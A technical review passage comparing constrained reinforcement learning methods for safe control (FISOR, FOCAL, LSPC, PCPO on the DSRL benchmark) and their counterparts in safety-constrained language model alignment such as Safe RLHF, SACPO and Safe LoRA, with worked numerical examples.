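Keswani and colleagues prove that the variance of FOCAL's critic-driven update is at most proportional to $\sigma^2$. Doubling the critic's error from 0.5 to 1 therefore multiplies this bound by 4, whereas for AWR at $T=1/3$ it multiplies the variance by about 800,000. This comparison overstates the practical difference because it covers AWR without clipping. A critic with nearly correct values can also still slope the wrong way. The proof smooths out such local errors by adding random noise to the generated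 action before evaluating the critic, but the training objective does not include this noise.

A small, direct test supports the method. Keswani and colleagues replaced FOCAL's slope terms with clipped AWR and kept the critics and action selection the same. During training on AntVelocity and DroneCircle, the AWR version's cost fluctuated more and exceeded the limit several times, while the original's cost stayed below it.

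### Results on the DSRL datasets

Researchers usually compare these methods on Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL), a public benchmark of logged trajectories. The table shows averages from Keswani and colleagues, with cost limits of 10 per run for Safety Gymnasium and 5 for the other two groups. Costs in the table are given as multiples of the limit.

| Method | Safety Gymnasium (9 tasks) | Bullet Safety Gym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) | Tasks within the limit |
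|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all data | 0.49 at 7.67 | 0.72 at 10.58 | 0.40 at 3.21 | 0 of 26 |
| CDT | 0.61 at 3.65 | 0.63 at 2.09 | 0.25 at 1.45 | 10 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.52 at 12.58 | 0.71 at 10.63 | 0.59 at 7.48 | 1 |
| CPQ | 0.05 at 11.51 | 0.32 at 5.28 | −0.06 at 0.24 | 12 |
| COptiDICE | 0.32 at 6.96 | 0.55 at 7.64 | 0.63 at 10.26 | 2 |
| LSPC | 0.49 at 1.29 | 0.43 at 0.32 | 0.59 at 1.22 | 15 |
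| FISOR | 0.33 at 0.39 | 0.39 at 0.10 | 0.36 at 0.25 | 26 |
| FOCAL | 0.47 at 0.39 | 0.54 at 0.17 | 0.35 at 0.70 | 26 |

CDT is a sequence model that takes a desired return and cost as inputs. BCQ-Lag uses a Lagrange multiplier, CPQ gives unsafe and unfamiliar actions a high estimated cost, and COptiDICE reweights the logged data to meet a cost limit.

Only FISOR and FOCAL stayed within the cost limit on every task. FOCAL's reward was higher than FISOR's on 16 tasks and lower on nine. In MetaDrive, FOCAL's reward was about the same as FISOR's, but its cost was nearly three times as high.

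Zheng and colleagues used the same limits, and their figures for FISOR and the five older methods agree with these on the tasks both papers cover. Their Safety Gymnasium set has two pushing tasks instead of Hopper and Walker2d, so their FISOR average there differs, with a reward of 0.30 at a cost of 0.35.

The LSPC averages given earlier, from Koirala and colleagues, are harder to compare because they combine three cost limits for each task. On the navigation task CarGoal1, Koirala and colleagues report a return of 0.49 and a cost of 0.12 for FISOR, whereas Zheng and colleagues report the same return with a cost of 0.83. A cost of 1 in the LSPC paper therefore seems to allow much more harm. The limits don't explain all the differences, since LSPC trains without a cost limit. Its return on AntRun was 0.44 in its own paper but only 0.15 in the later test, so the set-up or variation between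 runs must also matter.

### Does the zero-violation rule explain the lost return?

FISOR's low reward on Hopper must come mostly from how it learned or selected actions. Koirala and colleagues call FISOR excessively conservative and attribute this to its hard constraint, but FOCAL uses the same kind of constraint and earned a reward of 0.83 with no cost, while FISOR earned 0.14 at a cost of 0.55. Even when FOCAL sampled only one action, and so could not filter out bad ones, it earned 0.50 at a cost of 0.40.

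The rule may matter more on Swimmer, where FISOR had a reward of −0.04 and FOCAL 0.13, both with zero cost, while LSPC had a reward of 0.62 and a cost of 0.62. But FOCAL's safety critic rejected all 16 candidates in a fifth of the safe steps on this task, so critic errors probably account for part of the difference.

In practice, neither method achieves zero violations. A cost of 0.39 on Safety Gymnasium means an average of 3.9 per run. The benchmark tests only whether the average stays within the limit, so aiming for zero violations earns no extra credit.

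Suppose a car is always in the same state and has two actions. Driving fast gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and driving slowly gives 0 for both. A zero-violation rule allows only slow driving, which earns no reward. If the limit is instead an average cost of 0.5 per step, the best policy drives fast half the time and earns an average reward of 0.5 per step. Zero violations may still be the right requirement, but if the task permits an average cost of 0.5, the stricter rule gives up all the available reward.

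### When the right multiplier does not give the right policy

With an average limit, extraction can fail even when the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is correct. Fast driving is worth $1-\lambda$ per step after the penalty, and slow driving is worth 0. Below $\lambda=1$ the best choice is always fast, which breaks the limit, and above $\lambda=1$ it is always slow, which earns nothing. At $\lambda=1$ every mixture of the two has the same penalised value, so the correct multiplier does not identify the equal mixture. A deterministic policy has to pick one action, so it either breaks the limit or earns nothing.

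*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves that the best constrained policies are always among those that maximise the penalised reward at the optimal multiplier. But other policies that maximise it can violate the constraint or earn too little reward. Such ties are likely to be common, because an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic solution, while a constrained one often requires randomisation. This difficulty is separate from the delay in updating the multiplier, and remains even if the correct multiplier is known.

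One remedy is to make the multiplier part of the state. During training, the policy learns the best action for each combination of ordinary state and multiplier. After training, the policy stays fixed, but the usual update rule keeps changing the multiplier while the system runs.

In the example, suppose the multiplier starts at 0 and changes at each step by 0.3 times the cost minus the limit. Each fast step raises it by 0.15 and each slow step lowers it by 0.15. The car drives fast for seven steps, until the multiplier reaches 1.05, and then alternates between slow and fast. The average cost is 0.53 after 100 steps and 0.503 after 1,000, and the average reward equals the average cost at both points.

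Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average costs satisfy the constraints with probability one, provided some policy satisfies them strictly and the measured costs are unbiased. The expected reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $\eta$ is the step size of the multiplier and $B$ is the largest possible difference between a step's cost and the limit. Here that bound is $0.3\times0.5^2/2=0.0375$.

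In a test of the method, a simulated agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions. All 100 runs met the requirements. But the task had no other reward, so the experiment does not show how much return the method preserves. The guarantee also allows violations early in a run, like the seven fast steps above, so it is unsuitable when a single violation is unacceptable.

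Random policies offer another way out. FOCOPS and CVPO add a KL term that favours staying close to an earlier policy, and this breaks the tie. If that policy chose both actions equally often, the target's probability of driving fast is

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\big((\lambda-1)/T\big)},$$

which is exactly 0.5 at $\lambda=1$. But the exponent again magnifies errors. If the multiplier is 0.9 instead of 1, the car drives fast 73% of the time at $T=0.1$, and more than 99.9% of the time at $T=0.01$.

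## What does each route cost to train and run?

The extraction methods train two to three times as many networks as PCPO, but the number of networks is a poor measure of the total resources a method needs. PCPO has to run the policy again before every update, whereas extraction reuses a fixed set of logs. Action filters need few networks but do much of their computation each time the system acts.

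The table compares six methods. PDO is the Lagrangian method that Yang and colleagues compared with PCPO, and USL is the filter that corrects actions by taking small steps on a cost critic.

| Method | Networks trained | Order of training | Extra work in training | Main settings | Work per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDO | Policy, 2 value networks | All together | Multiplier update | Multiplier step size | 1 policy pass |
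| PCPO | Policy, 2 value networks | All together, with a projection in each update | Products with $H^{-1}$ | Trust region, iterations, distance | 1 policy pass |
| USL | Policy, reward critic, cost critic | All together | Correction of unsafe actions | Penalty weight, limit, correction steps | 1 policy pass, then up to 20 gradient steps |
| FISOR | 6 critics, diffusion policy | Critics independent of policy | None | 2 temperatures, expectile, candidates | 16 actions denoised and checked |
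| LSPC | 6 critics, 2 encoders, decoder | Critics independent of policy | None | 2 temperatures, expectile, range of codes | 1 encoder pass, 1 decoder pass |
| FOCAL | 6 critics, encoder, decoder | Critics first, then all together | Slope of a critic at each generated action | 2 step sizes, 2 expectiles, candidates | 16 actions decoded and checked |

Of the six critics in the last three rows, three are for reward and three are for safety or cost. In each group, one network estimates the value of a state and two estimate the value of an action. The algorithm uses the more pessimistic of the two action-value estimates.

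A method with more settings does not always need more tuning. Zheng and colleagues used one set of values for FISOR on all 26 tasks, and Keswani and colleagues did the same for FOCAL. LSPC needed a wider range of codes on most Bullet Safety Gym tasks and an extra rule for discarding costly actions in MetaDrive. A fixed penalty has only one main setting, but Yang and colleagues found that choosing it took a lot of work.

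For offline methods, the main burden of tuning may be testing a setting, because the test can mean running an unsafe policy. Some settings can be checked without running the policy. For example, Zheng and colleagues chose the value of 25 for unsafe states by keeping the safety critic's average estimate near zero.

### PCPO's matrix products and fresh data

PCPO's reward step needs $H^{-1}g$, and the KL projection also needs $H^{-1}a$. The policy network for the four-legged robot has nearly 5,000 weights, so $H$ has over 20 million entries. For a network with a million weights, it would have a trillion. The conjugate gradient method avoids storing $H$ because each iteration only needs the product of $H$ and a vector, which takes about as long to compute as a few gradients.

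With 10 iterations for each of the two vectors, an update needs about 20 such products. The L2 version needs only 10, because its projection does not use $H^{-1}$. CPO also computes both vectors, so the KL projection adds no matrix work. PCPO also does not need CPO's line search. Yang and colleagues reduce the work further by reusing the reward step's matrix in the projection, which is reasonable when steps are short.

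How many iterations are enough depends on the condition number $\kappa$ of $H$, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. By a standard bound, the relative error after $k$ iterations is at most

$$2\Big(\frac{\sqrt\kappa-1}{\sqrt\kappa+1}\Big)^k.$$

For $\kappa=100$, the upper bound on the error is 27% after 10 iterations and 4% after 20. For $\kappa=10{,}000$, it takes about 200 iterations to guarantee an error of at most 4%. An accurate projection can therefore take ten times as many iterations when the matrix is poorly conditioned.

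PCPO recomputes its safety projection at every update. CUP avoids PCPO's Fisher matrix calculations but runs a second round of gradient descent per update.

Gathering data may require more resources than any of this. On the circle task with the four-legged robot, PCPO used at least 225 million fresh samples. FOCAL's dataset for Ant has about 2,250 runs, or some 2.2 million steps if the logged runs are as long as the test runs. Training draws about a billion samples from this dataset, using each step around 450 times. The tasks differ, and FOCAL's logs also had to be collected, with constraint violations along the way. But many later training runs can share the same logs, whereas PCPO needs new data, and risks new violations, each time.

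### Measured training times

Koirala and colleagues trained LSPC for a million steps in about 3.5 hours on an RTX 3070, a consumer graphics card. Plain imitation of the logs took 35 minutes on the same machine, so the critics and the second encoder made training about six times as long. CPQ took about as long as LSPC. The sequence model CDT took 3.5 hours for only 100,000 steps.

FOCAL took about 3 hours for a million steps on an A100, a much more powerful data-centre card, so the two papers do not show which method is faster to train. Using the critic's slope adds little computation in FOCAL because its policy generates an action in a single pass. With a diffusion policy, the same approach would require backpropagating through every denoising step, which FISOR avoids by using a weighted loss.

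Filters can also slow training, by a factor of up to 12 with the remedies for aliasing described earlier.

### The cost of each action

A policy trained with PCPO or a Lagrangian method needs one pass through a small network per action. LSPC needs two passes, one to choose a code and one to decode it, and does not use its critics after training.

A filter can take almost as little computation if there is a single linear constraint, but more general constraints may require solving an optimisation problem or simulating a fallback policy at every step. The filter usually has to stay in place after training, so the system must repeat this computation for as long as it operates. FAITH's filter network needs only one pass per action.

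A graphics card can process the 16 candidates of FISOR or FOCAL in parallel, but FISOR's denoising steps for each action have to run in sequence. Keswani and colleagues timed 1,000 steps of the Walker2d task, including the simulator, and FISOR took about 18 seconds while FOCAL took 1.43 seconds. Some of the gap may come from the software, since the two methods have separate code bases. A robot that makes 50 decisions per second has 20 milliseconds for each, so FISOR, at about 18 milliseconds per step, would barely keep up even on the test hardware. At 100 decisions per second, FISOR would be too slow, but FOCAL would still be fast enough.

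CPQ and COptiDICE took less than a second, but their constraint costs were about four times the limit on this task. FOCAL takes about half a second longer, which is worthwhile if it brings the policy within the limit.

Across five tasks, FOCAL's average return rose from 0.44 with one candidate to 0.54 with 16, then fell to 0.51 with 64. It stayed within the cost limit on every task at all three settings. With one candidate, FOCAL could skip the action critics because it has no choice to make, so the extra computation for more candidates mainly improved return on these tasks.

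FOCAL also evaluates its safety critic once per step to decide how widely to sample. It draws codes closer to the centre of the code space when the current state looks close to a violation. On CarGoal1, this brought the cost down to 0.80 times the limit, compared with 1.36 to 1.63 for three fixed settings.

### Do separate stages make training more stable?

In a typical Lagrangian method, the critics estimate the return and cost of the current policy, the policy learns from the critics, and the multiplier adjusts to the cost. Each one learns from a target that keeps changing. Suppose a car's policy becomes faster and its true cost rises from 20 to 30, with a limit of 25. A cost critic that has adjusted only halfway estimates 25. If the multiplier depends on this estimate, as it must when the policy cannot be run, it does not change and the car continues to drive at an unsafe speed.

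Zheng and colleagues argue that small errors can build up in such a loop and make training unstable. FISOR, LSPC and FOCAL avoid the loop because their critics never depend on the policy.

This one-way dependence matters more than the training schedule. LSPC updates all nine networks at every step, although its policy networks could equally well be trained after the critics are finished. FOCAL trains only the critics for the first 100,000 of its million steps and then trains everything together, which keeps the policy from learning from critics that are still close to random.

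The ablations do not test this argument directly, because Zheng and colleagues kept the stages separate in all of theirs. A direct test would train the same networks on the same data, once with the stages separate and once with them combined.

The benchmark results offer some indirect support. BCQ-Lag trains its critics, policy and multiplier jointly, while LSPC keeps its critics independent of the policy. Both methods estimate expected total cost. In tests by Keswani and colleagues, BCQ-Lag's average cost on Safety Gymnasium was about ten times LSPC's and also higher than plain imitation's. But the two methods also differ in how they learn values and extract a policy, so joint training may not be the main cause.

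BCQ-Lag can also fail consistently. On one MetaDrive task, its cost was 14.00 times the limit, with a standard deviation of only 0.06 over three training runs. LSPC's cost on that task was much lower but varied far more between runs (1.57, with a standard deviation of 1.43). On HalfCheetah, BCQ-Lag's cost did vary a lot (57.06, with a standard deviation of 8.29), while FISOR and FOCAL had no cost in any run.

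Independent critics are not enough for stable training either, since FOCAL's cost fluctuated more with AWR even though its critics stayed the same.

Training in stages can also slow tuning, because a setting that works well in one stage may cause trouble in the next. Koirala and colleagues tried a less pessimistic loss for LSPC's critics. The cautious policy earned more reward and stayed safe, but the reward-seeking policy built on the same decoder had higher costs. One therefore has to train the second stage to judge a setting for the first.

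### What happens when the cost limit changes?

PCPO and Lagrangian methods train a policy for one limit, so a new limit requires new training runs, which can start from the existing policy. If a PCPO policy has a cost of 25 and the limit falls from 25 to 10, the policy is 15 over the new limit. The update formula still works, but the guarantee for the next policy is weaker.

Offline methods with a cost limit can retrain on the same logs, but lowering the limit may not make the policy safer. Zheng and colleagues tested several such methods with three limits and found most of them very sensitive to the choice. In some cases, a lower limit led to a higher final cost.

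Retraining matters less if it is quick. BC-Safe imitates only the logged runs that stayed within the limit, so each new limit requires a new selection of runs and a new policy. This would take about 35 minutes at the speed Koirala and colleagues measured for plain imitation. In their comparison, BC-Safe nearly matched LSPC's return on Safety Gymnasium (0.38 against 0.40), but earned only 0.18 against 0.72 on MetaDrive, and it exceeded the limit on 4 of the 28 tasks. It also needs enough safe runs to imitate, and Keswani and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of runs in the Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah datasets had zero cost.

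If the cost limit changes, LSPC needs at most a new policy extraction. Its critics and decoder do not depend on the limit, so users can keep them and change only the range of codes available to the reward-seeking encoder. No formula links this range to the resulting cost, so finding the right range may take several test runs. Koirala and colleagues name the choice of range as a key limitation.

FISOR and FOCAL are designed for zero violations, so a new limit on total cost does not change their training, even if a looser limit would allow more reward. If the definition of a violation changes, for example so that a car must keep 2 metres from pedestrians instead of 1, the safety critics and the policy need retraining, but the reward critics can stay as they are.

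With a filter that limits the predicted cost of each action, engineers can change the limit immediately without retraining the cost model. The task policy learned under the old limit, so it may need further training to regain lost return.

Two other methods can adapt to a new limit without retraining. CDT takes the desired cost as an input, though it often exceeded the limit in the tests described earlier. The state-augmented method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues uses the limit only to update the multiplier while the system runs. If the limit on average cost in the earlier driving example falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and the step size stays at 0.3, each fast step raises the multiplier by 0.21 and each slow step lowers it by 0.09. These changes balance when the car drives fast 30% of the time, so the same trained policy meets the new limit in the long run.

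## Does the same choice arise in training language models?

A chatbot is also a policy, with the user's prompt as the state and a whole answer as the action. Training should make the answers helpful while limiting the harm they do. As with robots, developers can train for both aims at once, train for helpfulness and then correct the result, or work out the best safe distribution of answers and fit the model to it. But language models are usually trained with a penalty for moving away from an earlier model, which makes one kind of projection exact.

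### The constrained alignment problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a *reference model* $\pi_0$ that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model $r(x,y)$ learns to predict how much they will like answer $y$ to prompt $x$. A second model, $c(x,y)$, can learn to predict harm in the same way. The constrained problem is then

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E[r(x,y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E[c(x,y)]\le d.$$

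The KL penalty, with weight $\beta$, preserves the quality of the language and discourages the model from exploiting errors in the reward model.

Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain, and the model can refuse, describe a safe method, or give a fuller answer that includes a dangerous mixture of chemicals. The reference probabilities of these answers are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Only the last answer causes harm, with a cost of 1. Let $\beta=1$ and $d=0.2$.

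Without the limit, the best policy is each reference probability times $e^r$, rescaled to sum to 1. The products are 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48, which rescale to about (0.18, 0.29, 0.53), so the model would give the dangerous answer more than half the time.

### Why the right projection loses nothing

Let $\pi_r$ be this unconstrained optimum,

$$\pi_r(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

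Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_0)+\beta\log Z$. If we substitute this into the objective, the terms in $\pi_0$ cancel:

$$\mathbb E[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_0)=\beta\,\mathbb E[\log Z(x)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_r).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, so the best safe policy is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the unconstrained optimum $\pi_r$, which is the KL projection of $\pi_r$ onto the feasible set. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves the identity, and Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, also treat safety as a KL projection onto a safe set.

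The projection has the form $\pi^*\propto\pi_r\,e^{-\lambda c/\beta}$, where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. In the example, it lowers the dangerous answer's probability to 0.2 and keeps the ratio between the other two answers, giving about (0.30, 0.50, 0.20). The weight of the dangerous answer must fall by a factor of 4.49, so $\lambda=\ln4.49\approx1.50$.

Other corrections can meet the same limit and do worse. In the table, the objective is the expected reward minus the KL penalty.

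| Policy | Refusal | Safe method | Dangerous answer | Reward | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained optimum | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 1.03 |
| KL projection | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Straight-line projection of the probabilities | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Excess dangerous answers become refusals | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The KL projection is optimal only for the penalised objective. If only reward mattered, the best safe policy would never refuse and would get a reward of 1.2.

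### Where the identity stops helping

The identity is about the probabilities of answers, not the weights of a network. The distance between two sets of weights depends on how the network represents its behaviour. For example, multiplying a weight by 10 and dividing its input by 10 leaves every answer unchanged but changes which safe weights are closest. For the same reason, PCPO could stop at a worse policy with the L2 projection than with the KL projection.

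A network that can't represent every policy causes a different problem. The identity still holds for each policy it can represent, but the projection has to start from the true $\pi_r$, which the network may be unable to reach. Suppose it can represent only three policies:

| Policy | Probabilities | Objective | KL divergence from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.40, 0.10, 0.50) | 0.84 | 0 |
| B | (0.65, 0.15, 0.20) | 0.48 | 0.19 |
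| C | (0.20, 0.60, 0.20) | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Unconstrained training leads to A, which breaks the limit. Projecting A gives B because B is closer to A than C is, although C is also safe and much better.

Correcting one step at a time can also lose reward. Suppose the safe method and the dangerous answer begin with the same sentence, and a filter can only make that opening less likely. Reducing the dangerous answer's probability to 0.2 then also reduces the safe method's, which gives (0.69, 0.11, 0.20). The model now refuses 69% of the time instead of 30%, and the objective falls to 0.40. An exact correction would also account for how each opening might continue, but Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, point out that this means summing over all possible future words, which is intractable.

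Conversations add steps to the problem, because each answer affects what the user asks next. The identity still applies if $\pi_r$ takes future turns into account and the divergence compares whole conversations under the new policy. Correcting each turn separately does not meet these conditions. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) models such continuing interactions as a full CMDP and proves that its two methods, which adjust the policy and the multiplier together, converge to the global optimum.

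### Computing the multiplier before training

Once $\lambda$ is known, the constrained problem becomes ordinary training with the reward $r-\lambda c$. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, find $\lambda$ before they train the model. They minimise the *dual function*, which in the notation used here is

$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\log\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_0}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda(c(x,y)-d)}{\beta}\Big)\Big].$$

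The function is convex, and with one limit its only variable is $\lambda$. Its slope is the limit minus the expected harm under the target policy at $\lambda$. In the drain example, the harm is 0.29 at $\lambda=1$, 0.13 at $\lambda=2$ and 0.20 at $\lambda=1.5$, so a simple search finds the minimising $\lambda$ in a few steps.

All the expectations are over answers from the reference model, so evaluating them doesn't require a new model. Huang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, scored them for reward and safety, and used the scores to compute $\lambda$. The same scores can be used to compute $\lambda$ for any other limit, but each new $\lambda$ requires another training run.

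The training step resembles fitting the weighted targets used in control tasks, but it learns from comparisons. For each pair of answers, the algorithm randomly picks one as preferred, and is more likely to pick the one with the higher combined score. It then applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on these pairs without a reinforcement learning loop. The trained model approximates the target policy if there is enough data and the network can represent every policy.

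Huang and colleagues tested this on Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that gives both safe and harmful answers. Across eight safety requirements, the predicted improvement in safety closely matched that of the trained models, which nearly satisfied the constraints. But $\lambda$ came out too large with fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, particularly when the requirement was strict. This overestimate is another source of conservatism. A small sample may contain too few very safe answers, so reaching the required average takes a larger $\lambda$.

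A correct $\lambda$ can also give the wrong policy if training doesn't reach the target. With $\lambda=1.5$, if the network applies only 80% of the intended penalty to the dangerous answer, its harm is 0.25, which is over the limit. If it applies 120%, the harm is 0.16 and the model is too cautious.

*Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) addresses this with a multi-shot method, which trains the model, measures its safety, adjusts $\lambda$ and trains again. In the 80% case, it would raise $\lambda$ to about 1.88. In the paper's experiments, the one-shot method fell short of the target when the required safety improvement was small and overshot when it was large. The multi-shot method followed the targets more closely, but it requires repeated training.

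The paper bounds the remaining loss in terms of how well the network can approximate an arbitrary policy. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains models to write database queries, gives a similar result. If a network could represent every policy, non-convexity in its weights would not create a gap between the optimal values of the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version.

### Using the multiplier without retraining

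Chittepu and colleagues find $\lambda$ in much the same way but leave the model unchanged. Their method, LARA, can use *best-of-N* sampling, which generates several answers and returns the one with the highest $r-\lambda c$. Changing the harm limit requires only a new $\lambda$. On small Llama and Qwen models, the computed $\lambda$ met the limit, while smaller values exceeded it and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

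Best-of-N chooses the top answer, which is not the same as sampling from the target distribution, so $\lambda$ is not exact for it, contrary to their description. In the drain example with $\lambda=1.5$, the safe method scores highest, then the dangerous answer, then the refusal. Best-of-N returns the dangerous answer 24% of the time with two samples, 18% with four and 5% with eight. Harm therefore depends on the number of samples as well as on $\lambda$.

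In tests on 1,024 prompts with the Llama model, best-of-N balanced helpfulness and safety best among the methods that leave the model unchanged. When other models scored the answers, the methods that steer each word were safer but less helpful than the reference model, as one would expect if they suppress good answers along with bad ones. Safe RLHF, a fully trained model, had the best balance overall.

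### Safe RLHF: training everything together

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses the Lagrangian method. Annotators rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and two models learn from the rankings. Training then alternates between updating the language model and updating the multiplier.

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but that is hard to enforce, so they limited the average cost instead. Costs can be negative, so very safe answers can offset a harmful one. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 have an average cost of −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), their method, Safe RLHF, also has no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet even the average limit.

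Newer methods constrain more than the average. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) requires the probability of refusal to exceed a threshold for every unsafe prompt. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) uses a chance constraint, which limits how often harm may exceed a given level. Its main method caused less harm on two of three tasks than a version that adjusts multipliers during training, and about the same on the third. Task performance differed by at most 0.02 on all three. The main method needs an extra gradient computation for the constraint.

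Alternating updates can fail to settle when training language models, as they can in control tasks. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes "optimistic" updates, which use previous changes to predict the next one, and proves convergence for the final policy rather than only for an average over training.

### Training for helpfulness, then for safety

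*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) turns the exact projection into a training method called SACPO. SACPO first trains the model for helpfulness. It then trains the resulting model for safety, with that helpful model as the reference and $\beta/\lambda$ as the KL weight. In the example, the first stage would give (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) and the second would give (0.30, 0.50, 0.20).

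In theory the order of the stages doesn't matter, because the two exponential factors multiply. In practice the results were mostly similar but differed noticeably at some settings, perhaps because of limited networks or imperfect training. The proof depends on the direction of the KL divergence and does not cover other measures of distance.

SACPO doesn't compute $\lambda$, so Wachi and colleagues tried a range of values. In a variant that takes less compute, they trained one model with a deliberately large $\lambda$ and averaged its weights with those of the helpful model. Averaging the logarithms of the answer probabilities equally between models with $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=3$ would give exactly $\lambda=1.5$. Averaging weights only approximates this, but it worked well in their tests.

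### Safe LoRA: projecting the weights

Fine-tuning a safe chatbot for a new task can make it less safe, even if the new data contains nothing malicious. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by adding a small update to a model's weights instead of retraining them all. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) addresses the loss of safety by projecting the updates of selected layers onto a "safety-aligned subspace", a set of directions derived from the difference between the model before and after safety training.

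Suppose an update is $(3,4)$ and the safe direction is the first axis. The projection gives $(3,0)$. This removes any harmless skill the model learned through the second component and keeps anything harmful it learned through the first. The calculation uses neither reward nor measured harm, so the KL identity does not guarantee that the result is the best safe model, or even that it meets a given limit.

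After fine-tuning on purely malicious data, Safe LoRA kept the model about as safe as the original. When the data mixed benign and malicious examples, it reduced the damage from the malicious ones while preserving performance on the new task. But users have to choose the threshold that determines how readily it projects a layer. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which used Safe LoRA as a baseline, tuned this threshold between 0.1 and 1.0.

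Researchers disagree about whether a separate safe subspace exists. In tests on five Llama and Qwen models, *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that directions from safety training amplified both useful and harmful behaviour. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that safety training with LoRA overlaps very little with the model's existing main directions, with a similarity typically below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning. Both findings can be true, because a safety update may leave existing skills mostly untouched even if its directions also serve purposes unrelated to safety. Safe LoRA, however, needs directions that separate safe updates from harmful ones.

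### Over-refusal

For a chatbot, conservatism often means *over-refusal*, or refusing harmless requests. A model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because of the word "kill". *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes two benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, that test for this with harmless prompts that sound risky.

Wachi and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF often produces harmless but unhelpful answers. To test this, they measured helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, with GPT-4 as the judge. SACPO did better than Safe RLHF on both, provided it used DPO for the safety stage. Low helpfulness on harmless prompts can come from poor answers as well as refusals, so the helpfulness score is only an indirect measure of over-refusal.

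The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training in stages, because Safe RLHF used a reinforcement learning algorithm, whereas the successful versions of SACPO used DPO for at least one stage. Huang and colleagues also used DPO and found a better balance than Safe RLHF's, so the same caveat applies to their result.

Training in stages does not always work better. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes CS-RLHF, which trains for both aims at once, using a fixed penalty on harm, and compares it with SACPO on 1,172 prompts.

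| Method | Safe answers | Safe and helpful | Safe but unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS-RLHF | 919 | 827 | 92 |
| SACPO | 922 | 783 | 139 |

SACPO and CS-RLHF were about equally safe, but 15% of SACPO's safe answers were unhelpful, compared with 10% of CS-RLHF's. Some of these unhelpful answers may be correct refusals of harmful requests. The comparison measured safety with CS-RLHF's own cost model, which may favour CS-RLHF.
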